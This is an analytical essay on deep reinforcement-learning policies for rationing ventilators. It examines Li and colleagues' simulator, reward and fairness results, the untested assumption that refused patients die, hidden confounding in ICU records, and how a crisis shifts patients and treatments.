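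The sum may still be exact here, because Tang and colleagues also found cases where it is exact even though all three conditions are broken. Even when its values are wrong, the action with the highest sum can still be the right one. In a small example with two yes-or-no choices, the highest sum matched the best combination unless the two choices strongly undercut each other. Decisions to ventilate patients who compete for the same ventilators do undercut each other, so the sum could lead to the wrong action.

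The sum introduces some bias but gives steadier estimates from limited data, because what the network learns about one treatment carries over to combinations that doctors rarely used. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, found a similar benefit on sepsis records. Their proof that the estimates can be unbiased assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

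### The reward

Each day's reward combines survival, ventilator use and fairness:

R = (survivors − deaths) − 0.1 × (ventilators in use) − 1000 × KL

A survivor counts when they leave the ventilator alive. The deaths include patients who die on a ventilator and patients who never get one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are:

KL = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

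Here pₖ is group k's share of the patients who have needed a ventilator so far, and qₖ is its share of those who have received one. KL is zero when the shares match. The term has a minus sign here because the paper describes it as a penalty and the policies trained with it allocate more equally. The published formula adds it with a positive weight, which would reward unequal allocation.

KL divergence is tiny for realistic gaps between groups, so even a weight of 1000 produces a modest penalty. Without the fairness term, the policy gave ventilators to 84% of White patients and 72% of Black patients. Using the rates for all four groups, KL divergence is about 0.0013 and the penalty is about 1.3 a day, slightly more than the penalty for one death. Li and colleagues found that raising the weight to about 1000 made allocation more equal without reducing survival, but raising it further reduced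 survival. At a weight of a million, saving lives had little influence on the policy's decisions.

The penalty of 0.1 a day for each ventilator can also outweigh the reward for a patient's survival. Rewards and penalties shrink by 5% for each day of delay (γ = 0.95), so a patient who is certain to survive after ten days on a ventilator brings a reward of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.80, for a net value of −0.20. A patient with a 50% chance of survival after two days has an expected reward of zero and a penalty of 0.195. The two are worth almost the same, before counting how other patients could use the eight extra days. In a severe shortage it makes sense to favor short stays, since several short-stay patients can use one machine in turn. But the researchers chose the 0.1, and it stays the same whether ventilators are nearly sufficient or desperately short.

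Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. Without the penalty for ventilator use, normalised survival (survivors as a percentage of those who would survive with no shortage) fell from 85.4% to 84.6%. Without the term for survival and death, it fell to 76.0%, about the same as with a lottery.

### A simulator built from real patients

The records come from 11,773 intensive-care admissions of ventilated patients aged 18 to 95, between 15 March 2020 and 15 January 2023. To remove anomalies, Li and colleagues left out anyone who spent more than 30 days on a ventilator, which also excluded the patients who used a ventilator the longest.

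The researchers assume that the hospitals had enough ventilators throughout, and city figures support this for Chicago in the first wave. Chicago Department of Public Health's *Daily Ventilator Capacity* (2020) counted 1,025 of the city's 2,103 ventilators in use at the end of 28 April. Records from such a period contain no rationing, so the researchers had to simulate it.

The simulator creates an artificial queue of real patients. Each simulated day, it draws an average of 12 new patients at random from the training admissions, and an allocation protocol assigns the available ventilators. Patients who receive a ventilator then follow their own hospital records day by day until they recover or die, as they did in reality. The simulator therefore doesn't have to predict how an illness will develop on a ventilator. Because it returns patients to the pool when they leave the simulation, it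 can generate as many days of rationing as training requires.

The records do not show what happens to patients who are refused a ventilator, so the main experiments assume that they all die immediately. Li and colleagues took this assumption from *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021), but also tried versions in which some refused patients survive. Patients in the main simulator cannot wait for a ventilator, so none of them corresponds to patient B in the earlier example.

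In Li and colleagues' design, a patient who gets a ventilator keeps it until they recover or die, even if someone with far better prospects arrives later. The researchers chose this rule because doctors and ethicists disagree about taking a ventilator from one patient to save another. New York's guidelines allow it, while Maryland's protocol has no procedure for it.

The researchers divided the admissions by date:

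| Use | Admission dates | Admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 15 March 2020 to 14 July 2021 | 5,455 |
| Validation, for choosing settings | 15 July to 14 October 2021 | 1,047 |
| Testing | 15 October 2021 to 15 January 2023 | 5,271 |

This is a stricter test than splitting the patients at random, because the policy has to work on later patients than those it learned from. The test period also covers more than a year, so it includes seasonal changes in demand, which the simulator omits because its average stays at 12 arrivals.

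### Two sources of training data

In what Li and colleagues call the off-policy setting, the network's own policy allocates the ventilators in the simulator. They train the network on data from the simulated days, use the improved policy to generate new data, and train again. As when training a network to play a video game, the new data can correct overestimates of a choice's value.

In the offline setting, the multiprinciple protocol allocates the ventilators using a combination of SOFA score and chronic illness. Li and colleagues ran this protocol in the simulator once, stored the results and trained the network only on them. They say this imitates the early stage of a crisis, when hospitals ration by an existing protocol and look for improvements later.

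The offline data are therefore a fixed set of simulated decisions about real patients. The hospitals in the study never had to ration ventilators, so the data contain no records of doctors doing so.

### Results with 40 ventilators

Li and colleagues trained a separate network for every capacity from 1 to 85 ventilators, 85 being the highest daily demand in the validation and test periods. Each network took less than half an hour to train on one graphics processor. They report the results for 40 ventilators in most detail. The parity ratio is the lowest allocation rate of any group divided by the highest, so 100% means equal rates.

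| Policy | Normalised survival | Patients given a ventilator | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.17% | 75.60% | 96.89% |
| Youngest first | 77.24% | 75.65% | 86.39% |
| SOFA | 80.88% | 77.92% | 92.37% |
| Multiprinciple | 81.99% | 78.34% | 90.68% |
| Network without fairness term | 84.76% | 81.80% | 86.91% |
| Network with fairness term, offline | 85.29% | 81.96% | 95.27% |
| Network with fairness term, off-policy | 85.41% | 81.90% | 95.24% |

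The networks beat every fixed protocol on survival, and the two with a fairness term were more equal than any protocol except the lottery. A decision-tree rule from earlier research had a survival rate of 76.16%, only slightly better than the lottery. The off-policy network's survival rate was 3.4 percentage points higher than the multiprinciple protocol's. If about 75% of the test patients actually survived, as in the full dataset, that is roughly 135 more survivors over 15 months.

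All these figures are averages of ten runs. The standard deviation of survival for each network was about 0.2 points. The lead over the multiprinciple protocol is much larger than this, but the 0.12-point gap between the off-policy and offline networks is smaller. The runs all used patients from the same hospitals, so the standard deviations don't measure how results would vary between hospitals.

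Li and colleagues describe 40 ventilators as a shortage of about 50% relative to demand on the busiest day. The test period had about 11.5 admissions a day, and patients in the dataset spent an average of 4.8 days on a ventilator, so a typical day would have had around 55 patients who needed one. With 40 ventilators, even a lottery can therefore serve three-quarters of them. Bhavani and colleagues simulated a much harsher shortage, with two patients competing for each ventilator.

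The networks also had the highest survival when Li and colleagues averaged over all levels of shortage. The curves for the SOFA and multiprinciple protocols were almost identical to each other, and the curves for the three versions of the network were almost identical to one another.

### Where the extra survivors come from

The policy could save more people by choosing patients who are more likely to survive or by choosing patients who need a ventilator for less time, so that each machine serves more people. The table suggests that the shorter stays matter most. Compared with the multiprinciple protocol, the off-policy network raised the share of patients who got ventilators by 3.6 percentage points and the share of possible survivors who were saved by 3.4 points. If the overall survival rate was about 75%, roughly 78% of ventilated patients survived under either policy, so the network was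 no better at picking survivors and saved more people by treating more patients with the same 40 machines.

An additional experiment in the 2023 version supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues dropped the rule against withdrawal and let each protocol reallocate all the ventilators every day. Survival under the lottery, which uses no medical information, rose from 75.2% to 83.1%, higher than the multiprinciple protocol had achieved without withdrawal. Survival probably rose because someone who needs a ventilator for one day has to win only once, while someone who needs it for two weeks has to keep winning, so ventilators pass quickly to patients with short stays.

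Under daily reallocation, survival was 88.5% with the multiprinciple protocol and 90.5% with the network that included the fairness term. The network's lead shrank from 3.4 points to 2.1, and the multiprinciple protocol with withdrawal did better than the network without it. In this simulator, then, allowing withdrawal affects survival more than using a deep Q-network does. But withdrawal means taking ventilators from people who are still using them, and survival rates can't show whether that is acceptable.

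Li and colleagues also tested how much the network gains by considering all the patients together. They trained a Double DQN on one patient at a time and used its estimate as a priority score. This version reached 83.4%, against 82.0% for the multiprinciple protocol and 84.8% for the transformer without a fairness term. That is about half of the transformer's gain over the protocol, though Li and colleagues describe the one-patient version as having limited effectiveness. A hospital might still prefer it, because staff can check a score for one patient more easily than an estimate that changes with everyone else in the unit.

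Double Q-learning also helped. When one network both chose and valued the next action, survival fell from 85.4% to 84.3%, and results varied about twice as much from run to run. Overestimating action values therefore does some harm even in the off-policy setting, where new data can correct the estimates.

### Differences between racial and ethnic groups

Without a fairness term, the network was trained only to save lives and free up ventilators. It gave ventilators to 84.45% of White patients and 72.48% of Black patients. This gap of about 12 points is much wider than the 4.5-point gap under the multiprinciple protocol, which the network was supposed to improve on.

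A lower chance of survival is an unlikely explanation, since 23.6% of Black patients in the dataset died, compared with 24.9% of White patients. Length of stay is a more plausible explanation, though Li and colleagues do not test this inference. Black patients spent an average of 5.9 days on a ventilator, compared with 4.3 for White patients. The reward favors short stays because it includes a penalty for each day on a ventilator and because a ventilator that is free sooner can save someone else.

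If this is the cause, the problem could well recur in other hospitals. *Racial Disparities in Length of Stay Among Severely Ill Patients*, a study of 102,362 adults with sepsis or acute respiratory failure, found that Black patients stayed in hospital about a day longer than White patients. The usual explanations, such as differences in how ill patients were on arrival and in their intensive care, did not explain the gap.

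But length of stay can't be the whole explanation. Hispanic patients had the longest average time on a ventilator, 6.5 days, and the highest death rate, 28.1%, yet the same network gave ventilators to 81.71% of them. They were also the youngest group, with an average age of 56, which may have made the network more likely to give them ventilators. The averages may also be misleading, because a few very long stays can raise a group's average while most of its patients need only a day or two. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the network's decisions on Black and White patients with the same expected stay.

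The fairness term narrowed the gap to about 3 points, with 79.95% of Black patients and 82.80% of White patients receiving ventilators. Survival rose slightly, from 84.76% to 85.41%. Adding a second goal could raise survival because the network without the fairness term was also trained to save ventilator days and to give less weight to later recoveries, and it may not have found the best policy even for that reward. The fairness term did not lower survival in this experiment, but this is only weak evidence that it would raise survival elsewhere.

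Equal allocation rates also do not guarantee equal survival, which the parity ratio does not measure. To equalize the rates, the network has to use a patient's race or a proxy for it. Li and colleagues list race and ethnicity among the dataset's variables. A hospital that adopted the policy would let race influence who got a ventilator, and lawyers would probably examine this closely, given the earlier federal reviews of state protocols.

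### How much the offline result proves

Li and colleagues conclude from the close match between the offline and off-policy networks that their methods "provide the foundation for safe deployment in the early stages of health crises." The offline result is good evidence for the narrower claim that, within this simulator, it hardly matters which protocol was used to collect the data.

The 2023 version repeats the offline training with data from three other protocols:

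| Protocol that collected the data | Its own parity ratio | Survival under the trained network | Parity ratio of the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 86.39% | 85.24% | 94.70% |
| Multiprinciple | 90.68% | 85.29% | 95.27% |
| SOFA | 92.37% | 85.14% | 92.15% |
| Lottery | 96.89% | 85.30% | 91.73% |

Survival barely changes, while the parity ratio is lowest after training on lottery data. Li and colleagues explain that a lottery rarely produces unequal allocations, so its data contain few examples of the penalty for them and give the network little basis for avoiding them. They describe results from the other protocols as comparable to the off-policy network's, but training on SOFA data led to a parity ratio almost as low as training on lottery data did. On the whole, networks trained on data from the two more equal protocols allocated ventilators less equally, which fits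 their explanation but is not firm proof, because the standard deviations are as large as two points.

The simulator makes the task unusually easy, which helps explain why the offline network did so well when deep Q-networks trained on fixed data failed on Atari and simulated robots. The only two options for each patient are to ventilate or refuse, and in a shortage both happen many times under any protocol, so neither action is untried. Refused patients always die in the simulator, so the network also doesn't have to learn what happens to them from sparse data.

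The amount of data is unrealistic too. Each transition covers one day in the whole unit, and the replay buffer holds 16,000 transitions. If the offline set filled it, the network learned from 44 years of continuous rationing. A hospital system that rationed for 15 days, as researchers estimated for New York in 2020, would have 15 transitions. It could generate the rest with a similar simulator built from its own past admissions, but the network would then be learning from past patients and an assumption about refused patients rather than from the crisis.

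Li and colleagues come closer to the conditions of an early crisis when they train the network only on admissions from 15 March to 14 June 2020, about a fifth of the training data. Survival on the test patients was 83.70% and the parity ratio was 94.58%. Survival was still 1.7 points higher than under the multiprinciple protocol, half the lead of the network trained on all the data. This is encouraging because the test period began 16 months after the last of those admissions, and both treatment and the virus had changed by then.

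However, the experiment does not show how a learned policy would perform at the start of a crisis, because it trains on the first three months of the pandemic and tests on later patients. A hospital that waited three months for training data would have had no learned policy during the first surge, when New York came closest to formal rationing. Researchers could find out whether a policy learned in ordinary times would have worked then by training it on admissions from 2018 and 2019 and testing it on those from spring 2020. None of the experiments does this, because all the training data date from March 2020 or later.

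The test period is a useful check on gradual change. According to *Integration of individualized and population-level molecular epidemiology data to model COVID-19 outcomes*, the Chicago area had five waves of COVID-19 between March 2020 and March 2022. The main network trained on the first 16 months of that period and still beat the fixed protocols over the following winter and the year after it. But by then it had already learned from many COVID-19 patients.

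Only 12.2% of patients in the dataset had COVID-19, whereas confirmed or suspected cases made up a third of the patients on ventilators in Chicago on 28 April 2020. The study simulates a crisis by cutting the number of ventilators while keeping much the same mix of patients. These patients spent an average of 4.8 days on a ventilator, less than half of the ten days or so in the New York hospitals during the 2020 surge. The policy depends heavily on these lengths of stay because it saves lives mainly by predicting who will need a ventilator for only a short time.

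The earlier study by Bhavani and colleagues shows how much the choice of patients can matter. Of its 998 Chicago-area COVID-19 patients on ventilators, 37.8% died, compared with 25.3% in the later dataset. Its simulation drew two patients at a time and gave the ventilator to the one with higher priority. Youngest-first saved the most people, at 34.7% of all patients, followed by the multiprinciple protocol at 33.5%, SOFA at 32.9% and the lottery at 31.1%.

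In the later study, youngest-first came well below both SOFA and the multiprinciple protocol. The method may explain some of this reversal, because the earlier simulation ignored how long each patient needed the ventilator. But patients with COVID-19 also differ from other intensive-care patients, and Bhavani and colleagues warn against applying their results to other crises. If the order of the simple protocols can change, a learned policy's 3.4-point lead in a mostly non-COVID dataset may not hold in a COVID-19 surge.

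Li and colleagues point out that all their data come from one health system, so the policy may do worse elsewhere. They would also like to apply the method to intensive-care beds and ECMO machines, but lack the data. They list a further limit, that each number of ventilators needs a separate network. This would be awkward in a real surge, when supply can change quickly. The New York system found dozens of extra machines within weeks. A hospital could switch networks whenever its total changed, but each network was trained in a simulator where the total never changed, so none would have learned to plan for an upcoming delivery.

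Demand in the training simulator is just as steady. Arrivals are random and average 12 a day. More than 24 patients arrive on fewer than one day in a thousand, and a busy day doesn't make the next day any busier. The networks therefore never trained on a surge, when arrivals double and stay high for weeks.

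## What the records do not show about refused patients

Everyone in the ventilator study's records received a ventilator, so the simulator has no real outcomes for refused patients. Li and colleagues assume that these patients die immediately. They argue that ventilators are life-saving, that intensive-care patients are critically ill, and that collecting data on patients who need a ventilator and go without is impractical. They concede that the assumption may be too pessimistic.

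### Survival on a ventilator and benefit from one

An example with two new patients, again with invented numbers, shows why the assumption matters. Patient C has an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator and a 60% chance without one. Patient D has a 50% chance with a ventilator and no chance without one. The hospital has one ventilator, and both patients would need it for the same length of time.

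| Decision | C's chance | D's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilate C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ventilate D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Suppose patient C has an 80% chance of surviving with a ventilator and a 60% chance without one, while patient D has a 50% chance with one and no chance without. Ranking them by their chance of survival on a ventilator puts C first. Ranking them by how much the ventilator improves their chance puts D first, because D gains 50 percentage points and C gains only 20. Hospital records can supply both patients' chances with a ventilator, but not C's chance without one. If the model counts every refusal as a death, C appears to gain 80 points and the model gives C the ventilator. This is the wrong choice whenever C's real chance without a ventilator is above 30%, because C then gains less than D.

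The network in the ventilator study compares the value of ventilating each patient with the value of refusing, so in principle it ranks patients by benefit. But in the simulator every refused patient dies, with the same penalty of 1, so patients differ only in how well they do on a ventilator and how long they need it.

This is especially concerning because the policy saved more people mainly by favoring short stays. Patients who need a ventilator for a day or two may also be more likely than others to manage without one. If so, the policy gives many ventilators to people who gain relatively little from them. The study's data cannot show whether this happens.

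### What happens to patients who are refused

Most evidence on refusal concerns intensive-care beds. In *Causes and Outcomes of Intensive Care Admission Refusals*, an audit of a rural teaching hospital in South Africa, 47% of refused patients died within seven days. The death rate was 84% among patients staff considered too sick to benefit and 6% among those they considered too well to need the bed. The audit cites similar rates, 80% and 6%, from a study by Bouneb and colleagues.

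Patients turned away only for lack of a bed or other resources most closely resemble those who would be refused a ventilator in a shortage, but their death rates varied. In the study by Bouneb and colleagues, 27% of patients refused for lack of a bed died. None of those refused for lack of resources at the South African hospital died, perhaps because staff arranged better care on the ward while they waited.

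Other hospitals report high survival among patients refused intensive care. *Factors Influencing Triage Decisions in Patients Referred for ICU Admission* found that 87% of refused patients at an American hospital left alive. *Triage of Critically Ill Patients* followed 231 people whom doctors had judged too well for intensive care. Two died within four days, and 14 needed intensive care within a week.

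Many of these patients probably did not need a ventilator, so their survival rates are weak evidence about people in severe respiratory failure. Refusal is surely more dangerous for someone who cannot breathe unaided. But the studies do show that the risk varies greatly between groups of refused patients.

Doctors also disagree about when a patient needs a ventilator. *Evaluating the impact of longitudinal treatment strategies* (2026), a study of London intensive-care patients, cites an earlier analysis that found little difference in 30-day mortality between early and delayed intubation. This suggests that some patients can safely wait for a ventilator, but it does not show that they can manage without one, because patients in the delayed group could still get one if they got worse.

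### Lowering the risk for everyone at once

Li and colleagues tested their assumption by lowering the probability of death after refusal in steps from 1 to 0.1, using the same probability for every patient. The results below are normalised survival percentages for 40 ventilators.

| Probability of death after refusal | Lottery | Multiprinciple | Network | Network's lead over multiprinciple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
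| 1 | 82.86 | 88.40 | 90.54 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 86.37 | 90.87 | 92.44 | 1.57 |
| 0.2 | 91.02 | 94.18 | 95.42 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 94.27 | 96.12 | 96.36 | 0.24 |

The first row almost exactly matches the study's results for daily reallocation, so this test probably also allowed staff to withdraw ventilators. The test therefore starts from the 2.1-point lead found with reallocation, not the 3.4-point lead in the main experiment.

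The network's lead in survival shrinks partly because fewer people die from a shortage under any policy when refusal is less dangerous. When refusal means certain death, the multiprinciple protocol loses 11.6% of possible survivors to the shortage and the network loses 9.5%, which is about 18% fewer. This relative advantage stays between 17% and 23% until the probability that a refused patient dies falls to 0.2. At 0.1 it is 6%, and the two survival rates are within one standard deviation of each other. The network still allocates ventilators more equally at 0.1, with a parity ratio of 98.1% compared with the protocol's 94.0%.

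Li and colleagues conclude that their method works across different levels of urgency. Their test supports this if the risk of death after refusal is the same for everyone, but it cannot detect the mistake in the example of C and D. Let p be that risk, the same for both patients. If everyone who doesn't die from being refused survives, a ventilator adds 0.8 − (1 − p) to C's chance of survival and 0.5 − (1 − p) to D's. If they instead have the outcome in their hospital records, it adds 0.8p to C's chance and 0.5p to D's. C gains more in both cases for any p above 0.

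D should go first only if C's chance of surviving without a ventilator is more than 30 percentage points higher than D's, and a uniform p never produces so large a difference. A better test would vary the risk between patients, for example by assuming a 40% risk of death for those with mild respiratory failure and near-certain death for those with severe failure. Li and colleagues could run this test with their existing data, which include the respiratory part of the SOFA score. The risks would still be assumptions, but the test would show whether the network's lead depends on treating all refusals alike.

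### Two ways to fill the gaps in a sepsis benchmark

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), a benchmark for sepsis treatment, shows how much an assumed outcome can change how good a policy appears. Its simulator, built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients, sorts patients' conditions into roughly 700 states and offers 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy's value is the proportion of simulated patients who survive.

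Choudhary and colleagues estimate the effect of an action in a given state only if clinicians took it there more than 20 times. When they tried a threshold of five, the best policy appeared to save 96% of patients, compared with 77% in the real data. They suspect that it relied on rare treatments that had happened to turn out well. With the higher threshold, the best policy appears to save a more believable 88%, but many more actions have no estimated effect.

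*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines how the benchmark fills these gaps. Only 2,238 of its 17,825 state-action combinations, about one in eight, have enough records. By default, the benchmark gives every other action the average effect of the well-recorded actions in the same state, which Alif and colleagues call the *mean rule*. The software also offers a *terminate rule*, which treats any rarely recorded action as fatal. Choudhary and colleagues reject these invented deaths because an algorithm could greatly improve its score just by learning to avoid them.

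A policy that picks treatments at random has a value of 0.78 under the mean rule, about the same as the clinicians' own policy, but only 0.01 under the terminate rule. The clinicians' policy falls from 0.78 to 0.42 there, because almost half of its simulated patients receive at least one rarely recorded treatment.

Alif and colleagues use the two rules as bounds. Until a policy first takes a rarely recorded action, its results depend only on well-recorded ones and are the same under any assumption. Nothing that follows can be worse than death, so the terminate rule always gives a lower bound. The mean rule gives an upper bound if rarely recorded actions have *no hidden benefit*, meaning that they are no better than the average of the well-recorded ones. Without that assumption, the upper bound has to allow for the possibility that every patient who receives a rarely recorded action survives:

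upper bound = lower bound + probability of ever taking a rarely recorded action

The random policy takes at least one such action for 98.9% of patients, so its true value could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.997. For the clinicians' policy, the range is 0.416 to 0.892.

One policy is certain to be better than another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Alif and colleagues compared policies from 20 learning methods and looked at the pairs in which at least one policy sometimes takes rarely recorded actions. Without further assumptions, the bounds showed which policy was better in only 6.6% of these pairs. This rose to 46.3% when they assumed no hidden benefit, but fell to 24.9% when they allowed a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit.

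A separate comparison of 19 policies included a version of BCQ that could still choose rarely recorded actions. It ranked third under the mean rule, but its value could be as low as 0.705, so the bounds do not establish that it was better than any of the other 18, including the random policy.

The bounds also rely on the estimated effects of well-recorded actions being correct. In a different sepsis simulator, where the true effects are known, the bounds settled 152,237 comparisons, all correctly. When Alif and colleagues instead estimated those effects from simulated records, about one in ten of the settled comparisons was wrong.

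### What an interval for ventilators would look like

The main ventilator experiment already uses the equivalent of the terminate rule, so its survival rates are lower bounds. With 40 ventilators, they are 75.2% for the lottery, 82.0% for the multiprinciple protocol and 85.4% for the network. The upper bound assumes that patients never do better without a ventilator than with one. At best, everyone who would have survived on a ventilator also survives being refused one, so the upper bound is 100% for every policy. The three intervals overlap too much to tell which policy is best.

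Comparing two policies on the same patients can narrow the range, because anyone whom both policies refuse has the same outcome under both. Of the patients who would survive with no shortage, the network refuses 14.6% and the multiprinciple protocol refuses 18.0%. Let x be the percentage whom both refuse. In percentage points, the network's lead is then somewhere between

−(14.6 − x) and 18.0 − x

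Li and colleagues report how many patients each policy refuses, but not how many both refuse. If both refuse the same 10% of patients, the network's survival rate could be anywhere from 4.6 percentage points below the protocol's to 8.0 points above it. If the protocol would also refuse everyone the network refuses, the overlap is 14.6% of patients and the network's lead is between 0 and 3.4 points.

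The same calculation shows how wrong the assumption of certain death would have to be to erase the network's lead. In the worst case for the network, all the possible survivors refused only by the network die, while a proportion u of those refused only by the protocol live. The network stays ahead as long as u is below 3.4 / (18.0 − x), which is 19% if the two policies refuse entirely different people and 43% if x is 10.

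Among patients refused an intensive-care bed, survival was far above 19% in every group except those staff considered too sick. Survival without a ventilator is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much. The calculation also assumes that refused patients who live do not come back to compete for a ventilator.

### Why patients who never had a ventilator cannot stand in

Intensive-care databases contain many patients who never had a ventilator, but most of them were not refused one. Their doctors thought they did not need one, often for reasons the database does not record. Researchers who try to learn the outcome of refusal from these patients may therefore be misled.

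*Hidden confounding* occurs when something missing from the data affects both which treatment patients get and their outcome. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 are visibly struggling to breathe and 100 are comfortable. Doctors ventilate 75 of the struggling patients and 25 of the comfortable ones. Among struggling patients, 40% die with a ventilator and 80% without, while 4% of comfortable patients die either way.

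| | Ventilated | Not ventilated |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling patients | 75, of whom 30 die | 25, of whom 20 die |
| Comfortable patients | 25, of whom 1 dies | 75, of whom 3 die |
| All patients | 100, of whom 31 die | 100, of whom 23 die |

Ventilation saved 30 of the 100 patients who received it, because 61 would have died without it and only 31 did. In the database, though, the death rate is 31% for ventilated patients and 23% for the others. A network trained on these records would learn that refusing a ventilator is safer than giving one.

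Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, found this pattern in three large intensive-care databases. In all three, ventilation appeared to increase hospital deaths among the patients who received it, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, sex, SOFA score and vital signs. Doctors usually have good reason to ventilate the patients they choose, so the researchers call this result a "near-certain signature" of hidden confounding. They give the doctor's impression of how hard a patient is breathing as an example of a missing factor.

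Plečko and colleagues then looked for missing factors in clinical notes. They matched 2,000 pairs of patients who, based on their records, were about equally likely to be ventilated, but only one patient in each pair had been. For each pair, they listed medical terms found only in the ventilated patient's notes. They deleted each term in turn to see whether this lowered a language model's estimate of the chance of ventilation. They judged 17 of the 20 most frequent terms, including fluid around the lungs and pneumonia, to be plausible reasons for ventilating someone.

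Adjusting for these 17 factors did not significantly change the estimate, and ventilation still appeared harmful. The researchers suspect the notes are too incomplete, since even important conditions appear in only a minority of them. They propose showing doctors such pairs and asking why they treated the two patients differently. The answers could reveal what hospitals should start recording, if doctors can explain their own decisions.

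The bounds for the sepsis benchmark do not account for hidden confounding either. When Alif and colleagues hid patients' diabetes from a benchmark built on their simulator, 44% of the comparisons that the bounds seemed to settle were wrong, up from 7.5%.

### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers who cannot measure a hidden factor can still ask how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, do this for sequences of decisions. They use a number Γ (gamma) to limit how much the hidden factor can affect treatment. For any two patients with the same record, but with different values u and u′ of the hidden factor,

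odds of treatment given u ≤ Γ × odds of treatment given u′

The odds are the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. If Γ = 1, the hidden factor has no effect. In the example above, the odds of ventilation are 3 for struggling patients and 1/3 for comfortable ones, so Γ has to be at least 9.

For each Γ, the analysis gives a range of possible values for a policy, whereas an ordinary estimator gives a single figure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting the ordinary estimate if the range is narrow and collecting data on the missing factor if it is wide. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the stricter approach of using a policy only if the lower end of its range passes a set threshold.

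Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on simulated sepsis patients, with a hidden factor that influenced only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. They set the true Γ to 5. Giving antibiotics was the better policy, and they could confirm this with their method for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. With a cruder way of calculating the range, they could confirm it only up to 1.75, so a wide range is sometimes due to the method rather than the data.

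Someone still has to choose a plausible Γ. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which uses a related measure, suggests comparing the hidden factor's influence with that of recorded factors, but calls the choice of limit "an important yet unresolved issue".

Hidden confounding distorts results much more when it affects many decisions in a row. Namkoong and colleagues describe a treatment that has no effect, given to patients half of whom will recover anyway. Suppose doctors can partly sense who will recover, and treat those patients on 59% of days and the others on 41% (a Γ of only 2). Of the patients treated on all ten days, 97% recover, compared with 3% of those never treated. The treatment would appear to work even with an infinite number of records.

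The single-decision version suits a ventilator policy that lets patients keep the machine until they recover or die, since the main choice is made once. With daily reallocation, the hidden factor could affect the choice every day. Both versions need records of similar patients who received each option. The ventilator study has no refused patients, so its data would not yield a range for any value of Γ.

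### Why more data or a more cautious algorithm does not help

Ten times as many records from hospitals with enough ventilators would give more precise estimates of how C and D do on a ventilator, but would still not show how C does without one.

The cautious algorithms described earlier cannot supply the missing outcome either. BCQ would rule out refusal for every patient because the real records contain no refusals, and no hospital could follow such a policy in a shortage. CQL would lower the estimated value of refusal, but the records contain no basis for lowering it less for C than for D. IQL would learn only from patients on ventilators.

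The simulated data do contain many refusals, but the simulation assumes that every refused patient dies. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* says CQL and IQL reduce extrapolation but "cannot repair unidentified causal effects".

The most useful new records would come from patients who needed a ventilator but did not get one for reasons unrelated to their health. A lottery would produce such records, because the winners and losers would be alike on average. If a hospital used a lottery to break ties, as Idaho's plan allowed, it could later compare the two groups without bias from what doctors had seen at the bedside. Until such data exist, clinicians have to use their judgment to estimate C's chance of surviving without a ventilator, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

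## How a crisis changes the patients, the hospital and the data

Even if a lottery one day shows C's chance of surviving without a ventilator, that figure will reflect the diseases, treatments and staffing of one period. A crisis can change all three, and the resulting damage depends on which part of the model no longer matches the hospital.

| What the crisis changes | What no longer matches |
|---|---|
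| Which patients arrive | The states |
| The disease or its treatment | The transitions |
| Arrivals and length of stay | The cost of occupying a ventilator |
| The number and training of staff | The effect of ventilating someone |
| Testing and record-keeping | The inputs |
| Ethical priorities | The reward |

### Different patients

Most patients in the ventilator study did not have COVID-19 and were ill in a different way. Average SOFA grades in the dataset of Li and colleagues were 2.7 out of 4 for heart and circulation, 2.5 for the nervous system and 1.9 for breathing. Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) describes almost the reverse pattern in 675 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators in the southwestern United States: 83.5% had a grade of 3 or 4 for breathing, and 95.1% had 0 or 1 for circulation. The contrast is probably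 exaggerated, because sedation on a ventilator raises the nervous-system grade and doctors may have scored the two groups at different stages.

A new mix of patients does limited harm if the network has already trained on plenty of patients of each kind, because each kind still responds to treatment as before. The risk is greater when the network has to extrapolate to a combination that was rare in the records, such as severe lung failure in someone whose other organs all work.

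The mix of patients also kept changing during 2020. *Monthly trend in mortality and length of stay among coronavirus disease 2019* reports that the average age of COVID-19 patients at 302 American hospitals fell from 64.1 in April to 58.8 in July. *Changes in characteristics and outcomes of critically ill COVID-19 patients in Tyrol* reports that the median age of intensive-care patients in that Austrian state rose from 64 in the first wave to 72 in the second. An update that suited the American hospitals in July could therefore have made an Austrian policy worse.

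### A new disease and new treatments

When the transitions change, old records lead to wrong predictions, however many records there are. Before 2020, some patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, improved quickly and did well. *Rapidly improving acute respiratory distress syndrome in COVID-19* found that quick improvement was uncommon with the new disease and that patients who did improve quickly were no more likely to survive. A network trained on older cases might predict from one good day that the ventilator will soon be free. This mistake would matter most if ventilators were reallocated daily, because who keeps one would then depend on the estimate.

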